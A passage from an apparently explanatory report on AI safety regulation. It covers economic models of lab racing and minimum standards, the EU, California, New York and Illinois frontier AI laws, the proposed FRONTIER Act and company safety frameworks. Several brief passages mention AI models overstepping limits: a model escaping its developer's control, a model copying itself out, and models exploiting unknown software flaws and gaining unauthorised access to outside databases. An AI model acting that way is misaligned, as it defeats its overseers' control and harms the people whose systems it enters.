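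In this model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, taking all the computing power they previously used for customers. If they used the same share for safety but chose their pace jointly, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

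The size of this effect depends on some strong assumptions. Labs in the model earn nothing from current customers, so they lose no revenue when they take computing power away from those customers. The 75% starting risk comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend 50% on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, a common pace can cut the risk by at most 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The warning that labs may use a safety gain to go faster is more useful than the particular percentages.

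In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would restrain themselves without a regulator. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is a risk only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can change its own speed at any time, including in response to the other.

If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, and the firms can settle into advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of capability. The intermediate range then covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Both firms would prefer the slower pattern in that range,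 but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A common minimum might be easy to enforce there, since both firms already want the slower pace it would require.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, finding that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams choose once and cannot retaliate, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up. Real companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, which is a reason to prefer the newer result when considering disclosure rules.

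Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. A large advantage to being first can make both release too early. But if private testing reveals little, a firm may wait for its rival to try the technology on the public, and there can be fewer early releases than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation of premature releases may be warranted, since governments have few ways to shrink a first mover's advantage. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which the developer of an open-weight AI cannot do.

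### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Many AI products start with a general-purpose model from one company, which a specialist company then adapts for a use such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that imposing a weak safety minimum on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version, the provider raises safety from zero to some level and the specialist may raise it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, which the two companies share. They bargain over the shares in the paper, but the effect is easier to see with a fixed equal split:

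| Rule | Added by provider | Added by specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The minimum of 0.49 can reduce safety to that level, which is below what the companies would reach without any rule. The provider moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to do all the safety work for almost no profit. With an equal split, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum. A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire, because a specialist that stays in business has to exceed the level reached without a rule.

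The last row shows how a stricter rule can benefit both companies. Each company gets only half the revenue from any safety it adds, so each adds too little. Both could promise to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the provider had spent the money. With the rule, the provider can rely on that promise. A rule can also be too strict. If the provider had to reach 1 and the specialist 2, each would spend everything it earned.

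Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers the product's safety, provided costs rise with the square of the safety added. The proof also assumes that revenue rises with safety and that the provider can count on the specialist to comply. In a numerical example with three specialists, a minimum on them alone reduced safety in two of the three products. A minimum in one field would give a provider less reason to cut back on safety if it had thousands of customers in unregulated fields.

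### Minimum quality when buyers cannot judge

Customers often can't tell how safe a product is, so a safer one may not earn more. Leland studied the general problem in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Suppose a careful AI product costs 60 to make and buyers would pay 100 for it, while a careless one costs 20 to make and buyers would pay 40. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both sell at the same price, and the careless seller makes 40 more on each sale. Sellers stop making the careful product, buyers come to expect carelessness, and the price falls to 40. Requiring every seller to meet a minimum standard brings back the careful product and raises profit per sale from 20 to 40.

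A minimum standard hurts buyers who were content with the cheap version. Leland therefore found that minimum standards increase welfare in some markets but are not generally the best possible solution. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification might work better because people could still choose an uncertified seller. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that quality tends to fall in such markets but argued that this is not a sufficient reason to impose a minimum.

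Certification is much less attractive when the victim is not the buyer. Someone who buys a cheap, uncertified model suffers almost none of the harm if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon. The case for a compulsory minimum against catastrophe therefore rests mainly on harm to outsiders. Leland's argument about ignorant buyers does not depend on such harm.

Leland also warned that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high, because a high standard keeps out competitors and raises prices. Critics of plans to slow AI development similarly complain that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. But an industry may also have good reasons to police itself. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that suppliers may gain from setting and enforcing their own standards, though the incentive weakens as membership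 grows or monitoring becomes more expensive. On this account, self-regulation is more plausible for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of research groups.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

A rule can also discourage risks that are worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of many rounds in which developers either pay for safety precautions or skip them and move faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. As in evolutionary game theory, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

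If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without intervention. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads, even though everybody would do better if all were safe. Below 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, because their speed more than makes up for the chance of losing the prize, so punishing all unsafe behaviour would lose those gains.

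Han and colleagues propose instead letting developers promise one another to be safe and penalising only those who break the promise. Developers who refuse to promise go unpunished, but those willing to promise stop taking precautions when they face one who refuses. In simulations, refusal and unsafe behaviour dominated where the risk was low. Commitments improved safety in much of the middle range of risk, though developers who broke their promises could survive if punishment was inefficient. The regulator doesn't need to know the level of risk in advance, which is an advantage with new technology.

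But this model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If it also killed bystanders, fewer of the low-risk races would be worth running, and the right to refuse would be much harder to defend. For catastrophic risks, the argument for a voluntary system over a compulsory minimum depends on that assumption.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a related game on 338 people. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Each unsafe move raised a player's own chance of losing everything after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

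Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. Both results went against the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, with roughly 1.8 times the odds in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

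The evidence is only suggestive because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. It fits the idea that a common minimum could help because players would no longer see a rival cutting corners, but the experiment did not include a minimum. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same game.

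Most of the models also treat AI development as a winner-takes-all race, which may be wrong. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticizes such work for concentrating on these races and neglecting the social context of AI development, including joint safety testing between labs. The models also treat safety as a single number and usually assume that firms obey whatever rule applies to them, while real rules have gaps in coverage. Legislatures can learn from the models the conditions under which a weak or partial minimum could backfire, but not how often those conditions hold or what number to write into the law.

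### A race to the top or a higher floor

Some people in the industry expect competition to improve safety. Anthropic popularised the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a leading company can pressure others to follow by showing that safety and commercial success go together. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which are methods for making a model behave as intended.

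The argument that competition makes AI safer is convincing for faults that customers notice. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that companies hurry to fix unreliable models because they annoy customers. But Adler argues that this pressure doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough, so even if the leaders behave well, everyone else needs to meet a minimum standard. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as evidence that the race works, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months after Anthropic's.

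Later evidence supports both sides. About a dozen frameworks were in place by late 2025, so the practice had spread well beyond the first few companies. But twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found that the gap between firms in managing risk was widening, and pointed to the lack of a "common regulatory floor".

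The two-team illustration can accommodate both arguments. Suppose customers reward safety enough to restore half the score a team loses by being safe. A leader 0.2 ahead can then choose a safety level of 0.4 without falling behind, twice as high as before. If customers restore 80% of the loss, it can choose complete safety. But if the teams are tied and safety still lowers their scores on balance, both end up at zero safety, because either could overtake the other by being slightly less careful. When customers restore half the loss, a minimum of 0.3 for both teams raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.7 and that of tied teams from zero to 0.3.

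## What laws and bills set as the minimum

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models have legal safety duties in the European Union and California, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The four laws mainly require a developer to write down how it will manage severe risks, follow that plan, and tell the government when something goes wrong. None of them sets a maximum chance of catastrophe.

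The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a separate Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The American laws are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, summarises the European and Californian duties. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) and the law firm Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois duties.

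| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and offer it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
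| What triggers the duty | Offering the model in the EU | Reaching the revenue line, releasing a new model, or having an incident | As in California | As in California |
| What they must do | Assess and limit severe risks, secure the model, use outside testers for most new models | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | Much as in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
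| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who checks | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency management agency and attorney general; independent auditors |
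| What follows a breach | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits 1 January 2028 |

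The European compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall under the European rules but not the state laws. Its developer would have to increase the training text from 20 trillion to about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures comply with the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

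### The common core

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template. A large developer publishes a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it finds dangerous capabilities, protects model weights from theft and responds to incidents. It also assesses its models for catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, by acting on its own to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or by escaping its developer's control.

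The European Code covers many of the same risks and adds harmful manipulation. It also sets more specific standards for testing. A developer should normally use independent outside testers for a new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days before release, enough computing power and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards.

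The incident-reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident. In California, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious security breach within five days, including a theft of weights that has not hurt anyone. It must also report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days, and other serious harm within 15 days. If the problem continues, it must send updates at least every four weeks.

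California protects employees who assess or manage risk when they report activities by their employer that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them every month what it has done about their complaint. The Code also forbids retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Illinois adds duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

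Illinois also requires audits, but not until 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty to publish a framework starts then too. The framework delay should matter little, because California already requires the same companies to publish frameworks.

### Developers choose their own limits

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding. This improves on the Massachusetts toxics law, which required companies to write a plan but not to follow it. However, the developer still chooses the limit in the framework.

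Suppose company X's framework forbids releasing any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than half of test attempts, and company Y sets its limit at 1%. X can lawfully release a model that helps 40% of the time, while Y breaks the law if it releases one that helps 2% of the time. X's limit is public, so customers and journalists can object to it. The attorney general can sue X if its framework omits a required topic or if X exceeds its own limit, but not because the limit is too loose.

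This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The Illinois audits won't remove that incentive, because auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An auditor could therefore give X a clean report and Y a bad one.

Europe goes somewhat further. Under the Code, signatories must define in advance which systemic risks they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write these criteria themselves, but the AI Office can question the criteria. The Code also sets a minimum for security that companies can't lower. They must protect against outside attackers who don't work for a state and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. This is close to an outcome requirement, although a company could meet it and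 still have weak defences against foreign governments.

The fines differ even more than the duties do. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company in its large tier. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the European maximum would be $600 million. The Californian fine could still hurt a company by drawing attention to the violation, but the amount alone is unlikely to change the company's decision about a valuable model.

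### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for a national minimum is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) creates three tiers of developers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

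| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly audit against it; register with the government |
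| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test changes who is covered. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill but not in California, where its revenue is too low. A software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI would be a large developer in California if it had trained a frontier model, but not under the bill. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that has spent $20 billion but has almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework.

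Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue detailed rules setting "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" and review them every year. The bill lists what a framework has to describe, such as a developer's risk thresholds and how it decides whether to release a model. How much the rules could demand depends on how officials and courts read "minimum requirements". The Under Secretary might require only a fuller description. On a broader reading, the rules could also exclude thresholds that are too loose, so that company X could no longer choose 50%. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which makes the broader reading harder to defend in court.

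The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

Unlike the state laws, the bill would require a licensed independent assessor, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

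The standard is a cost-benefit test, and a fairly lenient one if assessors read it in the most obvious way. For a model with a benefit of 100, in the units used earlier for plans A, B and C, the benefit outweighs the expected loss from a catastrophe as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10% for a loss of 1,000, or below 0.2% for a loss of 50,000. The acceptable risk rises with the model's benefit. If the benefit were ten times larger, the limit for a loss of 50,000 would be 2%, and for a loss of 1,000 the test would permit any risk short of certainty.

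It is even weaker than a duty to choose the best plan. With the loss at 50,000, plan B passes because its benefit of 80 exceeds its expected loss of 50, although plan C has a higher net benefit and a tenth of the risk. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, the regulator doesn't treat a power plant as safer because it is needed. The definition doesn't require a margin for uncertainty, though an assessor, whose methods need the Under Secretary's approval, could demand one.

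The bill also sets no penalty simply for having inadequate safeguards, though a very large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, denying access or failing to submit a report. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, which the developer must pass on to the Under Secretary. The public would see a redacted copy of the assessment, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the opinion. The licensing regulations must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary could add a firmer duty later.

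The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

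This part comes closest to a real baseline, because a company can't pay a fee and carry on. But it applies to an emergency and doesn't make safety a condition of release. A developer could release a model before any outsider had judged it safe, if it published the required report at the same time.

The ordinary penalties would still matter more than California's. A company that barely qualifies as very large averages about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a penalty of $1 million a day for a year would take more than a fifth of that revenue. The definition of an incident is also broader than California's, because it includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.

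### The bill's progress

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was pushing for a September session to amend it and add rules on containing models. This followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October, the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal, and commentators were comparing it with its rivals. If the bill has not passed both chambers and gone to the president when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will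 have to start again in the next one.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption, the rule by which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, can set a floor or a ceiling. Under a federal floor, every state must meet the national minimum but may demand more, as many do by setting a minimum wage above the federal one. Under a federal ceiling, states may not go further. American nuclear law, for example, bars states from regulating radiation safety even if they think the federal standard is too weak.

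If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, that would be the minimum for companies whether the law set a floor or a ceiling for states. A floor would let New York require reports within 24 hours, while a ceiling would bar state legislators from setting any deadline shorter than 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state law covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in these areas. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue under the federal law.

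The bill's preemption of state law has some gaps. The bill has no section on whistleblowers and doesn't list their protection among the preempted subjects, so California's safeguards for employees would probably remain in force. A state might also be able to forbid models above a certain level of risk, as long as it didn't require an audit or approval to enforce the ban.

A more immediate problem is that preemption could begin before the federal duties do. The preemption section has no start date, and a federal law normally takes effect when the president signs it. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and very large ones would have a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor able to take on a client. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rule that day,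 while the federal version would not bind anyone until 2028. A one-line amendment delaying preemption until the federal duties began would fix this.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies shouldn't face different rules in every state. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". So far there is little evidence of such a patchwork in frontier safety, because the state laws are so alike. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the urgent ones within 24, would mostly satisfy all three deadlines. The Illinois audit is an extra cost but doesn't conflict with anything in California.

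That could change. *The Next Web* reported that Florida's attorney general had proposed criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend AI companies. Under a federal floor, which states may exceed, the strictest state sets the rule for everyone because a developer usually releases the same model nationwide. People who trust Congress more than California will dislike this. But a federal ceiling, which states may not exceed, has the opposite danger, since one weak law lowers the standard everywhere. Illinois set a ceiling for its own towns and cities by letting only the state regulate AI, so its legislators evidently didn't object to the principle.

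Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years. The July bill has no such expiry date. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the subject, which may be the most useful safeguard against an outdated federal ceiling.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

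Companies have also asked for compulsory standards. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules that Congress later adopts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward "a common baseline". In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, a request that Fortune (2026) treated as contrary to the assumption that companies always want less regulation.

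In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. They would depend on models' capabilities and cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Lehane also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, and wrote that meeting the safety bar should take priority over increasing capabilities faster. OpenAI would support further state laws until Congress acted.

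OpenAI endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Governor Gavin Newsom later signed both, according to CIO Dive. Their sponsors wanted to make outside checks possible and credible, not to set a maximum level of risk.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's proposed floor would require much of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that large laboratories already do everything on the list, while a smaller company would need a whole department to comply. Lehane's proposal addresses the burden on smaller companies by exempting start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that large laboratories already comply. Still, a floor that the leader already meets can be valuable if it stops a close rival from cutting corners, as in the two-team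 race. A better test of the proposal is whether Congress could use it to stop a release that OpenAI wanted. Lehane supports shared rules on slowing down, which suggests that it could, but the essay doesn't specify the threshold or the body that would decide.

### Conditions from Americans for Responsible Innovation

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in summer 2026, sets six minimum conditions that a federal law must meet before it preempts any state law. Government, rather than developers, must have the final say on standards, and the standards must carry penalties. Models must undergo substantive testing before public release, with adequate safeguards if they prove dangerous. There must be a clear procedure for restricting the worst models, and someone independent must verify compliance. A law that meets all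 six conditions may preempt state laws only in the specific area it regulates.

ARI complained that no existing law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also said the Trump administration's actions amounted to licensing without rules, since the administration had restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

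The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. It has binding duties and a defined emergency procedure, which would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, it doesn't require a model to pass a test before release, and it relies on private assessors from the start, whereas ARI wants the government to do the assessments until a reliable market exists. The bill implicitly allows for an unreliable market by delaying the assessment duty until a licensed assessor has spare capacity and requiring Congress's auditors to report on the market every year.

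The sponsors defend the bill on practical grounds. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but said the country needs one that "can actually pass this Congress". Lehane similarly argued for action over perfection. This argument would be convincing if a modest federal law let states adopt stronger rules. Because the bill would prevent that, accepting a weak law now also means giving up stronger state rules later, so the sponsors need to show that Congress will return to the subject.

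### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

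The two bills also differ on how to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court, which gives no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court must weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

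Hashim's other main complaint was that the draft would preempt the state laws without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the agreed rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. The administration had restricted Anthropic's own models a few months earlier, and a company in that position will want protection from arbitrary orders. The public has an interest in that protection too, since officials could use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. But the draft could provide it without denying judges useful evidence. The FRONTIER Act offers a compromise: the Secretary can act quickly but has to justify the order at a hearing and then in court.

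Hashim credited Anthropic with stronger provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. The self-certifying evaluators matter most for a safety baseline, because a developer that can choose a lenient evaluator in effect sets its own standard.

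### "Trust but verify"

Some supporters of the current laws think it is too early to fix a limit on risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too soon, but harm may come first if they wait for proof. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their evidence. Government bodies can then check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

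This approach makes sense given the measurement problems discussed earlier, because a numerical limit written today might be badly wrong. Reports on internal use and near misses could improve the estimates. Companies would also gain experience with outside assessors before lawmakers let them block a release. Disclosure laws can pass, as SB 53 did, and New York and Illinois followed its model within a year.

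The Carnegie paper argues that disclosure is not enough. It says California should also build its capacity to test models, make sure that serious incidents are reported to the government, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

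For now, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Its requirement that companies tell the truth is valuable, but a developer whose framework allowed a 5% risk of catastrophe could truthfully report that its new model carried that risk, release it the same day, and still comply with the law. The law therefore sets a minimum standard for honesty and paperwork, and would set one for safety only if someone other than the developer could decide that 5% is too much.

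Disclosure may still be the right place to start, because a regulator that knows nothing about companies' precautions is unlikely to set sensible limits. The risk is that lawmakers never go further. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), but the legislature can ignore them. A stronger law would give the department a deadline to propose limits based on the evidence collected and require legislators to vote on them.

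## What companies have pledged as a minimum

AI companies have also promised many safety measures that no law requires. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what their models could do. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then available. The companies did not agree on a result that a model had to achieve in testing.

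In October 2023, shortly before an international summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of nine kinds of safety practice. One was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. The government offered the list as a voluntary reference for companies.

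Sixteen companies signed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, that set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risk below those thresholds, they would not develop or release it at all. That promise has the form of a baseline because profit is no excuse for exceeding a threshold, but each company chose its own thresholds.

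### What the safety frameworks share

In December 2025, METR checked twelve published frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for changing the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
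| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. They were also the only companies with conditions for halting both development and release, although the Seoul promise covered both.

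Two frameworks can contain the same element and still differ in strictness. A model met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gave a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considered how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a new model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, but a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help, the new model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's.

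Companies also differ in how firmly they word their pledges. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which doesn't commit it to using them.

### The White House accord

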